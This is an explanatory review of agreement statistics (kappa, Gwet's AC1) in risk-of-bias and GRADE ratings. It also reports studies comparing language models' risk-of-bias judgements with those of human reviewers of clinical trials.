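Gwet's coefficient, AC1, uses the same formula as Cohen's kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two labels, chance agreement is 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of items that raters give one of the labels, averaged across raters. This estimate assumes that raters guess only on hard items, and that few items were hard if nearly all of them get the same label.

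### The prevalence paradox

The choice between kappa and AC1 matters most when one label is much more common than the other. In both columns of this table, two raters agree on 84 of 100 trials.

| | Each rater calls 90 trials low risk | Each rater calls 50 trials low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both say low risk | 82 | 42 |
| Both say high risk | 2 | 42 |
| They disagree | 16 | 16 |
| Chance agreement, Cohen | 0.82 | 0.50 |
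| κ | 0.11 | 0.68 |
| Chance agreement, Gwet | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| AC1 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

Statisticians call this the prevalence paradox. The low κ reflects a real problem, although some see the paradox as a defect in kappa. In the first column, each rater calls ten trials high risk, but they agree on only two of those, and random picking would give them one in common on average. Such raters would be little help to a reviewer who wants to find the flawed trials. The 84% is reassuring if the only question is how often a second rater would change the label.

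AC1 can make raters look much more reliable than they are. If one rater calls 90 of 100 trials low risk and the other calls all 100 low risk without reading them, they agree on 90 trials. Their κ is 0, but their AC1 is 0.89.

The paradox also occurs in real ratings. *Real-world evaluation of interconsensus agreement of risk of bias tools* (Saadi, Hasan and colleagues, 2024) compared the ROBINS-I ratings that different review teams had given to the same non-randomised studies. The teams agreed on the rating for confounding in 60.5% of studies, and on the rating for how the researchers had classified the treatments in the same percentage. Yet κ was higher for confounding (0.40, against 0.27 for classification), while Gwet's coefficient was slightly higher for classification (0.52, against 0.50 for confounding).

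In *Operative Versus Non-Operative Management for Pancreatic Trauma* (2026), two investigators judged the risk of bias of systematic reviews and agreed on 79.2% of 24 judgements. κ was only 0.25 (95% interval −0.33 to 0.84), because most of the judgements were "high concern".

A κ of 0.2 in one study and 0.6 in another does not prove that the second group of raters was better. Comparing the two groups properly requires the full table of ratings, or at least the percent agreement and how often each rater used each label.

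### Agreement on GRADE

Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues applied GRADE to three systematic reviews from their own research centre (*From the Trenches*, 2012). Two of four raters independently rated each review. The raters had years of experience with systematic reviews and had read the GRADE guidance, but had no formal training in GRADE. The table shows κ, except where at least one rater gave the same answer every time. κ is uninformative in those cases, so the table shows percent agreement instead.

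| | Bronchiolitis (51 ratings) | Rotator cuff tears (24 ratings) | Hip fracture pain (36 ratings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | 0.41 | 33% | 0.06 |
| Inconsistency | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| Indirectness | 41% | 100% | 100% |
| Imprecision | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Overall grade | 0.44 | 58% | 0.18 |

Raters had low agreement on imprecision in every review, even though it looks like the most mathematical domain. They agreed well on inconsistency in two of the reviews, probably because they relied heavily on I² where they had a meta-analysis.

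Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013), in *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*, reached a more positive conclusion. After two training exercises, ten students of health research methods and 15 members of the GRADE Working Group independently rated the evidence for 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then using GRADE. With GRADE, the reliability of two raters rose from 0.31 to 0.66 among the students and from 0.27 to 0.72 among the members. With three raters it was 0.74 among the students and 0.80 among the members, and with four it was 0.79 and 0.84.

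Averaging the ratings of more people gives a more reliable result, even though the people agree with one another no more than before. If one rater has reliability r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters as kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). With r = 0.49, this is 0.66 for two raters, 0.74 for three and 0.79 for four, and with r = 0.56, it is 0.72, 0.79 and 0.84. These values match the published figures almost exactly, assuming that the paper's abstract swaps the two groups when it reports on three and four raters. So 0.66 and 0.72 are probably the reliability of two people's average rating, and comparing one person with another would give about 0.49 or 0.56. *A checklist designed to aid consistency and reproducibility of GRADE assessments* (Meader, King and colleagues, 2014) also describes the agreement between individual raters in this study as moderate.

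On that reading, the result is not far from the 0.44 in Hartling's bronchiolitis review, though still well above the 0.18 for hip fractures. Several other things could explain what remains of the gap:

- Mustafa's raters had trained for the task. The students did nearly as well as the GRADE experts, so a little training may go a long way.
- Mustafa's raters graded evidence that someone had already combined statistically. Hartling's raters also had to grade comparisons without a meta-analysis, and in two of the reviews some of the evidence came from non-randomised studies.
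- Hartling and colleagues describe no weighting, so a near miss probably counted as a complete disagreement. If Mustafa's measure gave credit for near misses, it would come out higher for the same ratings.
- Each of Hartling's figures depends on one pair of people, so two unusual raters could change it a lot.

Mustafa's study provides decent evidence that GRADE beats unaided judgement, because the same people rated the same outcomes both ways. But they always used GRADE second, so some of the improvement may come from having already rated the outcomes once.

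Experienced reviewers can also disagree. *Reliability Testing of the AHRQ EPC Approach* (Berkman, Lohr and colleagues, 2012) tested a system similar to GRADE that American review centres use. In the study, 22 experienced reviewers completed ten exercises about drugs for depression and rheumatoid arthritis. Agreement on the overall grade was only slight, and generally worse than agreement on the separate domains. It was not much better in the exercises that included only randomised trials. The reviewers all worked from the same prepared tables, which already contained a quality rating for each study, so differences in how carefully they read the trial reports can't explain the disagreement.

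Meader and colleagues split GRADE into small questions and measured agreement on each. Seven reviewers, six of them without formal GRADE training, used a checklist on 29 meta-analyses, two reviewers to each. Weighted κ was 1 for whether the confidence interval included both benefit and harm, and for the sample size and number of studies. The checklist left out the threshold for an effect that patients would care about. Hartling's raters had to use such a threshold to decide what these facts meant for the rating, which is probably why they agreed so much less on imprecision.

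Agreement was below chance on whether the patients and treatments in the studies matched the review question. The prevalence paradox may explain some of this. If each reviewer had answered "no" for two of the 29 meta-analyses, with no overlap between them, they would have agreed on 86% of the meta-analyses and still had a κ of −0.07. Meader and colleagues also suspect that the reviewers did not have a clear enough idea of the target patients.

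Raters who follow fixed decision rules throughout can agree almost perfectly. Kamso, Whittle and colleagues (2026) found AC1 values between 0.96 and 1.00 for such raters.

### Agreement on RoB 2

Raters using RoB 2 have not agreed well, despite its fixed rules. In *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)* (Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues, 2020), four people judged one outcome from each of 70 randomly chosen trials. Fleiss' κ for the overall judgement was 0.16 (95% interval 0.08 to 0.24). For individual domains, κ was 0.45 for randomisation, 0.30 for selection of the reported result and 0.22 for missing data. For deviations from the intended interventions, κ was 0.21 in trials where the raters assessed the effect of sticking to the treatment and 0.04 where they assessed the effect of being assigned to it.

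Raters agreed less on the overall judgement than on most domains, which makes sense because disagreeing about the worst domain is enough to make their overall ratings differ.

The raters had medium to high expertise and had agreed beforehand which outcome and effect to assess in each trial, but they did not practise together first. Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues reported on the first 30 trials in *Reliability and applicability of the revised Cochrane 'Risk of bias' tool*. The overall κ for those trials was 0.27 and the average time was 34 minutes. Over all 70 trials, κ was 0.16 and the average time was 28 minutes. The raters got faster with practice, but there is no sign that their agreement improved.

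Written instructions seem to help raters agree. Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2) improved*, studied four people who rated 80 results from 16 trials of cannabis for multiple sclerosis. In a practice round on five trials, the overall κ was −0.15. The raters then wrote instructions for answering the signalling questions for this disease and treatment. The practice round and writing took about 40 hours. With the instructions, κ was 0.11 on the first five trials and 0.42 on the other 11, and average time per trial fell from 168.5 to 41 minutes.

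The κ of 0.42 is encouraging, but it comes from different trials, and κ can rise just because the ratings are more evenly mixed. On the first five trials, agreement remained slight, even though the raters had written the instructions after working through them.

### When different teams rate the same study

Members of a team talk to one another and pick up the same habits, so comparing separate teams is a harder test. It is also closer to what a doctor faces when two reviews rate the same trial differently. In *A new method for testing reproducibility in systematic reviews was developed*, two reviewers re-rated 13 trials from a published review. They agreed with each other on 65% to 92% of the trials, depending on the domain. Their agreement with the original review ranged from 38% to 92%, counting a trial as half a match when only one of them agreed with the review.

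Most of these comparisons concern RoB 1. Armijo-Olivo, Ospina and colleagues (2014), in *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers*, had outside reviewers rate 109 physical therapy trials without seeing the ratings in the Cochrane reviews. κ was 0.02 for the overall judgement and, by domain, ranged from −0.04 for "other bias" to 0.62 for whether the random sequence was sound.

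Yao, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Disagreements in risk of bias assessment for randomized controlled trials*, compared ratings of 78 trials that were each assessed in more than one Cochrane review on high blood pressure. The ratings of overall risk of bias matched for 56% of the trials. Ratings for the blinding of the people who measured outcomes matched in 95% of cases, but those for the random sequence matched in only 24%.

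That 24% is surprisingly low, since Bertizzolo and colleagues had earlier found 81% agreement on the random sequence in a much larger set of 1,604 trials. Yao and colleagues quote an example that suggests a reason. One review rated a study of the cholesterol drug atorvastatin as high risk because it was a before-and-after comparison. Another rated it "unclear" because, without a placebo group, the question about random sequences did not apply. Of the 39 disagreements in this domain, 30 were between "unclear" and "high". Much of the low agreement could therefore come from one unsettled rule about such studies, in which case the 24% would be a poor guide to how reviewers handle ordinary trials.

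Saadi and colleagues found 171 non-randomised studies that at least two review teams had rated with ROBINS-I. The teams agreed on the overall judgement for 63% of them (κ = 0.40). Saadi and colleagues had expected team ratings to be more stable than those of individuals, because reviewers in a team usually settle on a joint rating before they publish it.

### Network meta-analysis

A network meta-analysis compares several treatments at once. If some trials compare drug A with a placebo and others compare drug B with a placebo, the reviewers can estimate indirectly how A compares with B. This gives raters more to judge. They can apply a version of GRADE by hand or use CINeMA, a web application that automates part of the process.

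In *Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development, and Evaluation and Confidence in Network Meta-Analysis*, Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2025) split 13 assessors into four groups and had each group apply both GRADE and CINeMA to two networks. Agreement on GRADE, measured by Gwet's coefficient, ranged from 0.49 for a network on epileptic seizures to 0.70 for one on stroke. For CINeMA, it ranged from 0.02 for stroke to 0.73 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. These coefficients are not comparable with the 0.16 for RoB 2, which was a kappa.

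The two methods gave identical ratings for the seizure network, which had few or no indirect comparisons. For stroke, the largest and most complex network, agreement between the methods was only 0.42. *The GRADE Working Group and CINeMA approaches provided inconsistent certainty of evidence*, a comparison using evidence on opioids for chronic pain, also reported mismatched ratings.

In *An exploratory descriptive survey on the use of GRADE and CINeMA*, Battain, Lamiani and colleagues (2026) asked the same 13 assessors about their experience. Only six had used GRADE before and two had used CINeMA. The assessors found GRADE clear but slow and open to subjective judgement. They found CINeMA quicker, but its automation made it harder to understand how it had reached a rating. CINeMA had both the highest and the lowest agreement in the study. Automating steps doesn't guarantee agreement, because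 people still have to supply some of the judgements.

### Why raters disagree

Yao and colleagues read the notes in which reviewers had justified their ratings. The counts across the seven domains add up to 183 disagreements. In 100 (55%), the reviewers cited different information from the same trial. In 51 (28%), they judged the same or similar information differently, and in 32 (17%) the description was incomplete or unclear. These categories do not fully separate the causes of disagreement. The atorvastatin example is in the first category, although the reviewers in both reviews apparently knew that the study had no placebo group and only applied different rules to that fact.

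Raters can disagree when a trial report leaves out information. If a report states only that patients "were randomly allocated", one reviewer may trust this and another may answer "unclear". Asking the researchers for details can help, but not always. Two reviews had the same unpublished account of one trial, which described its method of assigning patients as "thought to be randomised but not entirely clear". One review rated the trial's risk of bias low and the other rated it unclear.

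More detailed reporting might even reduce agreement. In Yao's study, the reviews agreed about whether staff could foresee the next assignment for 13 of the 33 trials published by 1996, but only 6 of the 45 published later. Yao and colleagues suggest that older reports often described so little that reviewers had few labels to choose from. The atorvastatin studies may better explain the drop, since the drug only came into use around 1997.

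Raters can disagree because the grading rules are unclear. Hartling's raters disagreed about when to use the lowest GRADE level, "very low". Some thought that even a single study justified "low" and kept "very low" for cases with no evidence. The raters were also unsure whether the usual sample size rules apply when a treatment seems to make no difference. A team can settle such questions in advance, as Minozzi's raters did, but two teams may settle them differently.

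Hartling and colleagues found it essential to choose the smallest effect that matters before rating imprecision, but for some conditions nobody has established that threshold. Battain's assessors also found it difficult to choose one. Raters who use different thresholds can give the same evidence different ratings and both be right.

Raters can disagree because one of them has made an error. For one trial in Yao's study, one review noted that every patient had completed the trial, while another noted that 2 of 19 in one group had dropped out. Unless they were describing different outcomes or time points, one of them was wrong. Checking the trial report again should catch this kind of disagreement.

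Nobody seems to know how much each cause contributes to the disagreement. Berkman's experiment suggests that differences in judgement explain much of it when people grade a body of evidence, because her reviewers disagreed even with identical information. Having the same people rate the same studies again months later would help to separate lasting differences in standards from slips and passing moods.

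### Agreement and accuracy

Raters can agree perfectly and still be wrong. If a team decides to rate every company-funded trial as high risk, its members will have a κ of 1 but will mislabel many sound trials. The cannabis study shows that instructions can make raters more consistent, but it doesn't show that the consistent ratings were correct.

If each study has one correct rating, disagreement between two teams limits their accuracy, because at least one of them is wrong whenever they disagree. If they agree on 63% of studies, as in Saadi's comparison, their average accuracy can be at most 81.5%, and it could be far lower. This limit does not apply to disagreements about thresholds.

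Measuring raters' accuracy requires a standard other than the opinions of more raters. *Agreement was moderate between data-based and opinion-based assessments of biases* (Turner, Rhodes and colleagues, 2020) compared people's opinions about bias in trials with assessments based on data. Data from many trials can show how much a flaw distorts results on average, but usually not how much it distorted a particular trial. Gartlehner's test of GRADE used a better standard, later high quality evidence. Disagreement between raters may account for some of GRADE's poor result in that test, since random differences in grading weaken any prediction. But if raters consistently give weight to the wrong features of the evidence, training them to agree will not improve their predictions.

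## How well models judge risk of bias in single studies

Researchers have compared language models with human reviewers on many hundreds of studies, and agreement ranges from barely better than chance to nearly perfect. Differences between the models explain only part of this range, which also depends on the rating tool, the documents the model can read, whose ratings count as correct, and how many of the studies are sound.

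In an early study from 2024, Lai and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Claude to apply a modified version of Cochrane's older tool. *Human Versus Artificial Intelligence* (Taneri, 2025) reports that accuracy was high, at 84.5% for ChatGPT and 89.5% for Claude. Several later teams based their prompts (the written instructions for the model) on Lai's, but most got much lower agreement with RoB 2.

### Four models on 200 trials

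The fullest comparison is *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, by Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues. It appeared in March 2026, but the team ran the models between March and May 2025. They used 100 trials rated with RoB 1 in recent Cochrane reviews and 100 rated with RoB 2 in meta-analyses from four leading medical journals. Each model rated every trial twice, in separate sessions, using the full article and, when available, the trial protocol. The team compared the models' ratings with the published human ratings.

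| | κ with reviewers, RoB 1 | κ with reviewers, RoB 2 | Repeat κ, RoB 1 | Repeat κ, RoB 2 | Trials called high risk on RoB 2 (reviewers agreed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT o3 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 29 (11) |
| DeepSeek v3 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 26 (10) |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 2 (1) |
| Grok 3 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 13 (4) |

The last column follows from the published error rates, which imply that the reviewers rated 20 of the 100 trials as high risk.

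On RoB 2, all four confidence intervals for agreement with the reviewers include zero, so these κ values could be due to chance. The counts of high-risk trials look slightly better. o3 rated 29 trials high risk, including 11 of the 20 that reviewers considered high risk, whereas picking 29 at random would have caught about six. It still missed nine, which is far too many for a reviewer who wants to find the flawed trials.

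The drop from RoB 1 to RoB 2 is partly due to how the researchers measured agreement. The RoB 1 figures cover ratings of seven domains, while the RoB 2 figures cover only the overall judgement, which is harder to agree on. The two tools were also tested on different trials. Some of the other RoB 1 results look better than they are. When a model rated at least one domain of a trial as high risk, the reviewers had done so too in 93% or 94% of cases. But the reviewers had done so for about 87 of the 100 trials, so a model that flagged every trial would have been right about 87% of the time.

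Nyrhi and colleagues point out that trained people don't agree much better on RoB 2. Minozzi's four raters, for example, had a κ of 0.16. This comparison is a little generous to the models, because Minozzi compared individuals, while published ratings usually come from a team that has discussed them. Even if the comparison is fair, it only shows that a model predicts the published rating about as badly as another person would.

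Each model's repeated answers agreed with each other much better than they agreed with the reviewers' judgments, so random variation can't explain all of the disagreement. The models must also have applied different standards from the reviewers.

### What the model gets to read

The domain on selective reporting depends most on outside documents, because an assessor has to compare the published result with what the researchers had planned. The models in Nyrhi's study failed to find publicly available protocols, even when the prompt told them to look and they had correctly identified the trial's registration number. (The researchers used the chat versions with no additional features switched on, which may have limited their ability to search.)

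To see how much missing protocols mattered, Nyrhi and colleagues used the reviewers' own rating for selective reporting where there was no protocol, then recalculated the overall judgement. In one version of this analysis, κ for selective reporting rose as high as 0.96, but it was bound to rise because many of the reviewers' ratings were being compared with themselves. The overall κ, which is more informative, stayed at about 0.05 for o3 and reached only 0.19 for DeepSeek. Missing protocols therefore explain much of the disagreement about selective reporting but little of the disagreement about overall risk of bias. The researchers attribute the overall disagreement mainly to the models being too strict.

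*Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Evaluation of Risk-of-Bias* (Nagao and Kawakita, February 2026) also found that models were weak at judging selective reporting. Nagao and Kawakita gave ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the full text of 180 trials from reviews in an obstetrics journal and compared the models' RoB 2 ratings with the published ones. On selective reporting, all three models matched the reviewers on only 47% to 51% of trials, probably because the models could not check trial registries. ChatGPT-5 matched the reviewers on 69% to 80% of trials in the other four domains.

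A model that sees even less of a trial may miss serious flaws. Rose, Bidonde and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, gave the February 2025 version of GPT-4o only the methods sections of 75 trials, each from a different Cochrane review that had used RoB 1. They did this because ChatGPT could not take in a whole article when they planned the study. The model matched the Cochrane reviewers' overall rating for 50.7% of the trials, with a κ of 0.22. On randomisation alone it matched them for 78.7%, with a κ of 0.54. This makes sense, because methods sections describe how the researchers assigned patients but usually not how many dropped out. The model rated 12 of the 53 trials that the reviewers considered high risk as low risk.

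But models also go wrong when they have found the right facts. Lai, Lin and Liu finished *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment* by February 2025 and published it in September 2026. In their study, OpenAI's o3-mini-high applied RoB 2 twice to 29 trials from Cochrane reviews, and its domain ratings differed from the reviewers' in 74 cases. In 55 of these (74%), the model had picked out the same key points as the reviewers but drawn a different conclusion. In the other 19, it had relied on different information. In Yao's study of Cochrane reviews, by contrast, more than half of the disagreements between human teams involved different information, though the two studies may have classified disagreements differently.

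### Which people set the standard

Most of these studies treat published ratings as correct. Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues tested how much this choice matters in *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (July 2026). In April and May 2025, they had ChatGPT o3 apply RoB 2 to 50 trials, each from a different meta-analysis. They compared its ratings with the meta-analysis authors' ratings and with those of their own three-person panel, which had not seen the authors' ratings.

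| Comparison of overall ratings | Same rating | Weighted κ |
|---|---|---|
| Model and published authors | 36% | 0.14 |
| Model and panel | 46% | 0.23 |
| Panel and published authors | 54% | 0.36 |

The authors rated 12% of the trials as high risk, the panel 22% and the model 34%. Of the trials the authors rated low risk, the model rated seven as high risk and the panel rated three as high risk. Neither gave a low-risk rating to any trial the authors rated high risk. The authors may therefore have been too lenient, which may partly explain why the model looked strict. But a better standard would not have made the model look good, because it agreed with the panel less than the authors did.

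Published ratings can also contain plain mistakes. For one trial in Gandhi's data, the authors rated one domain as high risk but the trial overall as low risk, which contradicts RoB 2's rule unless they overrode it on purpose. Lai, Lin and Liu found what looked like a typing error in the Cochrane ratings of another trial. When they corrected it, the model's accuracy in one domain rose on the first run but fell on the second, because the second run's answer happened to match the mistake.

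A model may agree more with a panel assembled for a study than with Cochrane's reviewers. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Huang, Lai and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 40 trials from Cochrane reviews that used RoB 2, in runs that ended in August 2024. Across the domains, the model matched Cochrane's ratings 65% of the time and the ratings of the researchers' own three-person panel 74% of the time. Like the model, the panel looked only at each article's main text, and the researchers had adjusted the prompt until the model did well against the panel's ratings of six other trials. Both choices would favour agreement with the panel.

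Some of Cochrane's reviewers assumed that a trial had hidden its assignments properly because an experienced trial network ran it, even though the report didn't mention how assignments were hidden. The panel refused to make such inferences, but the reviewers were arguably right, since RoB 2's guidance recommends a similar inference about random sequences. A model that scores well against this kind of panel may have learned to be stricter than RoB 2 is meant to be.

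### Simple checklists and layered tools

A model can make errors at every level of RoB 2, from the signalling questions to the overall judgement. Huang, Lai and colleagues found that Claude's answers matched the panel's on 83% of the signalling questions, excluding two that almost none of the trials tested. Some errors were simple misreadings. In one case, the model quoted a statement that a psychologist had produced the random list with Excel's RAND function, then answered "no information" when asked whether the sequence was random. It also miscounted how many patients had finished a trial, which led to errors on later questions about missing data.

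The model sometimes answered the questions well but gave a domain rating that did not follow from its answers. In 20 trials assessed for the effect of sticking to the treatment, 55% of its direct ratings for deviations from the intended interventions matched the panel's. When the researchers instead applied RoB 2's rules to the model's answers, the match rose to 95%. Agreement changed much less in most other domains. Ordinary software can easily apply the rules, so there is little reason to ask a model to do it.

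Models often do better with checklists of explicit items, which give them less to combine. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping* describes a test of OpenAI's o3-mini on 33 articles, using 22 predefined criteria. Accuracy averaged 91.9% and was at least 81.8% for every criterion.

ROBUST-RCT, the simpler alternative to RoB 2 that Guyatt and colleagues favour, also seems promising, but the evidence is slight. In May 2025, Vidor, Casiraghi and colleagues had language models apply it to nine drug trials, which gave 54 judgements per model (*Assessing the risk of bias of clinical trials with large language models*, 2026). They measured agreement with a human consensus using AC2, a version of Gwet's coefficient that gives partial credit for near misses. Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview scored 0.69, Qwen3 0.65, GPT-4-turbo 0.60 and DeepSeek-R1 0.46. The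 three medical students who served as human raters had a Fleiss' κ of 0.49 with one another before reaching consensus. This κ gives no credit for near misses, so the higher AC2 values of three models do not show that they agreed with the consensus better than the students agreed with one another.

ROBINS-I, the tool for non-randomised studies, is at least as demanding as RoB 2. Wang, Murad and Rajjo (2026) tested versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT on 171 such studies that two human teams had already rated. They kept only the domain ratings on which both teams agreed, and they scored a model's rating only if it was the same on two runs. Both choices should have made the task easier, but Gemini matched the human overall rating for only 40% of the studies and GPT for 23%. Claude's agreement ranged from 14% to 69% across the ratings. The abstract reports an AC1 of 0.67 for Gemini alongside the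 40%. Plain AC1 corrects for chance, so it can't be higher than the raw agreement. The figure probably includes credit for near misses, in which case many of Gemini's errors were small.

A much larger study, from outside the literature on medical trials, shows more clearly which kinds of item are hard to score. In *Using Generative AI to Appraise the Quality of Medical Education Research Studies*, Aldalou, Brooks and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 1,423 papers with MERSQI, a checklist with six domains and a maximum of 18 points. They compared the models' scores with scores from earlier reviews, nearly all of them settled by consensus between two people. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

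Agreement ranged from 0.24 to 0.81 depending on the domain and model. It was highest for study design and type of data, which an article normally states outright. It was lowest for sampling, data analysis, and the evidence that a test measures what it should. For the last two, a rater has to judge whether the researchers' work was good enough, and careful readers could easily differ. Sampling looks more factual, so its low agreement is harder to explain.

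The models' total scores agreed fairly well with people's, with correlations between 0.65 and 0.69, partly because errors cancelled out in the totals. The models gave lower scores than people for sampling and higher ones for validity evidence.

### When one rating is much more common

Percent agreement depends as heavily on the mix of trials for models as it does for human raters.

Adam, Agai and colleagues published an extreme case in November 2026, in *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*. They gave GPT-5-mini (August 2025 version) passages from 128 observational studies of industrial chemicals called PFAS. Two human reviewers had already picked out the passages relevant to each of eight domains, so the model did not have to find them. Its ratings exactly matched the human consensus 64.5% of the time, with a κ of 0.20 and an AC2 of 0.88. The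 consensus was "low" risk of bias for 924 of the 1,007 ratings. The two reviewers gave the same rating 81% of the time, but their κ with each other was only 0.14. The reviewers did clearly better than the model by percent agreement but look no better by κ, and the model looks excellent by AC2.

Measured agreement also depends on how κ is calculated. Taneri ran GPT-4o in January 2025 on 84 trials from eight Cochrane reviews and reported a weighted κ of 0.51 for the overall RoB 2 rating. Nyrhi's values of 0.06 to 0.13 are unweighted, so they are better compared with the unweighted κ of about 0.33 that Taneri's published counts give. Of the 84 trials, 60 came from one review of exercise for Parkinson's disease, so the result may depend on how a single team applied the tool. The paper also reports that the model caught 53% of high-risk trials, but its own table shows 21 of 27, or 78%. The 53%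 is the percentage of the model's "high risk" ratings that Cochrane's reviewers agreed with.

Merging categories can raise the score much further. Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, tested GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5 on 97 trials from a single Cochrane review. With the original categories, accuracy was between 42% and 71%. With the ratings merged into two categories, it was between 90% and 98% across domains, and GPT-5 got every overall judgement right. Two categories per study are enough for Core GRADE, but a team that publishes RoB 2 ratings needs all three.

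Two other studies help show the effect of the mix. Di Pumpo, Riccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a large language model (ChatGPT) versus human researchers*, used a customised GPT-4 from February 2024 to apply RoB 2 to 36 trials of community health programmes, and found a κ of only 0.05. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment*, fine-tuned Gemma 2, a small open model, on 4,321 published RoB 1 ratings. They then tested it on 161 ratings from 24 new trials, using passages that clinicians had selected.

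The table shows each model's agreement with human ratings beside the agreement it would have reached by giving every item the most common human rating. The last column comes from the counts in each paper.

| Study | Published | Model and when it ran or came out | Model's agreement | Always giving the commonest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Di Pumpo and colleagues | June 2025 | GPT-4, February 2024 | 47% | 53% |
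| Huang, Lai and colleagues (panel, 20 trials on the effect of assignment) | June 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by August 2024 | 65% | 75% |
| Taneri | August 2025 | GPT-4o, January 2025 | 60% | 62% |
| Rose and colleagues | September 2025 | GPT-4o, February 2025 | 51% | 71% |
| Gandhi and colleagues (panel) | July 2026 | ChatGPT o3, April to May 2025 | 46% | 48% |
| Lai, Lin and Liu (domains, two categories) | September 2026 | o3-mini-high, by February 2025 | 73% and 76% | 79% |
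| Adam and colleagues | November 2026 | GPT-5-mini, August 2025 version | 65% | 92% |
| Li and colleagues | November 2026 | Gemma 2 with further training, 2026 | 73% and 74% | 68% |

Only the specially trained model beat the constant answer, and not by much. Most of the models were still of some use, because they could separate sound trials from flawed ones to some extent, which a constant answer can't do. But 75% agreement is no reason for confidence unless the paper also reports how common each rating was.

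The 95% that Huang, Lai and colleagues got by applying the rules should be read with the same caution. The panel had rated 19 of those 20 trials as high risk in that domain, so answering "high risk" every time would also have scored 95%.

### Too strict or too lenient

Many of the models rated studies as riskier than the human reviewers did. GPT-5-mini was stricter than the consensus in 33% of the ratings in Adam's study and more lenient in 3%. Most of the differences were small, such as "probably low" instead of "low". In 48 of the 74 disagreements in the study by Lai, Lin and Liu, o3-mini-high flagged a problem and the reviewers did not. In Nyrhi's study, o3, DeepSeek and Grok flagged at least some concern in 94% to 98% of the trials where the reviewers had, but also in many trials that the reviewers considered sound.

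Some models were more lenient than human reviewers, though. In Rose's study, GPT-4o gave the more lenient rating in 30 of its 37 disagreements with the reviewers, and Di Pumpo's GPT-4 rated five trials as high risk, compared with the researchers' nine. In the study by Nyrhi and colleagues, Gemini Flash 2.0 rated only two trials as high risk and missed more than half of the trials where the reviewers had any concern, although the paper describes its models as consistently over-flagging.

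Other tests also found lenient models. *Artificial Intelligence for Evidence Synthesis of Emerging Biologics to Improve Skeletal Health* (2026) reports that GPT-4o gave trials credit for sound randomisation because the article used the words "prospective RCT" or came from a well-known hospital. It also rated measurement as low risk whenever a trial had an objective outcome such as a laboratory test, even if other outcomes were subjective. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), which tested models on papers about microbes and cancer, GPT-5's ratings came closest to the experts', while Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the papers more favourably. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the most generous of the three models that scored education papers, adding almost a full point to the average total, mostly by overrating weak studies.

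Prompts may explain some of the strictness. Gandhi and colleagues told o3 to rely strictly on reported information and not to speculate. A model that infers nothing will find more problems than a person who follows RoB 2's guidance. If strictness is the main cause of disagreement, a team could correct for it by rating a sample of trials itself and comparing its ratings with the model's. That would not help with a model that flags the wrong trials, as o3 often did. The panel rated 11 of Gandhi's 50 trials as high risk and o3 rated 17, but only five trials were rated high risk by both.

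### Repeat agreement

Models often give a different rating when asked again. GPT-4o repeated its overall rating for 75% of Rose's trials. o3-mini-high repeated 89% of its domain ratings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeated 85% of its answers and ratings on average, but fewer than 70% of its overall ratings for the trials on the effect of assignment. When Adam and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini five times, all five ratings were identical in 62% of cases.

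Adam and colleagues found that running the model several times and taking the most common rating made little difference. Majority voting removes random errors, but it can't correct an error that a model makes nearly every time. In the ROBINS-I study, for example, Claude repeated its ratings for 80% to 98% of the studies, depending on the domain, and still agreed poorly with the human teams.

### Prompts, training and leaks

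Better prompts probably help, but they can't explain most of the spread in results. Nyrhi and colleagues, Gandhi and colleagues, Taneri and Lai, Lin and Liu all drew on the 2024 prompt by Lai and colleagues, but their results differ widely. Rose and colleagues tried several kinds of prompt on 25 trials, including one that ChatGPT wrote from the official guidance. The best prompt matched the reviewers' overall rating for only 10 trials.

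Further training on published ratings seems to help more. Given the same passages, the original Gemma 2 agreed with the reference standard on 52% to 60% of Li's ratings, and the trained version agreed on 73% to 74%. Li and colleagues left out selective reporting, which they considered impossible to judge from the documents they had. The test covered only 24 trials, and a larger model might have gained less from the training.

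A model may score well partly because information about the test leaked into its training data or prompt. Many Cochrane reviews are free to read online, so a model may have seen the ratings during training, as Taneri notes. Researchers may also adjust a prompt using the same trials they later test it on. Rose, Huang and their colleagues avoided that problem by setting aside trials for writing the prompt.

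Researchers rarely document such precautions. Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (June 2026), surveyed 229 studies that tested models on 440 review tasks, such as screening articles, extracting data and judging quality. For 99.8% of the tasks, the researchers did not report fixing the test set before they began improving the prompt. Their descriptions of the model were also often incomplete, scoring 0.30 on average on a completeness scale from 0 to 1.

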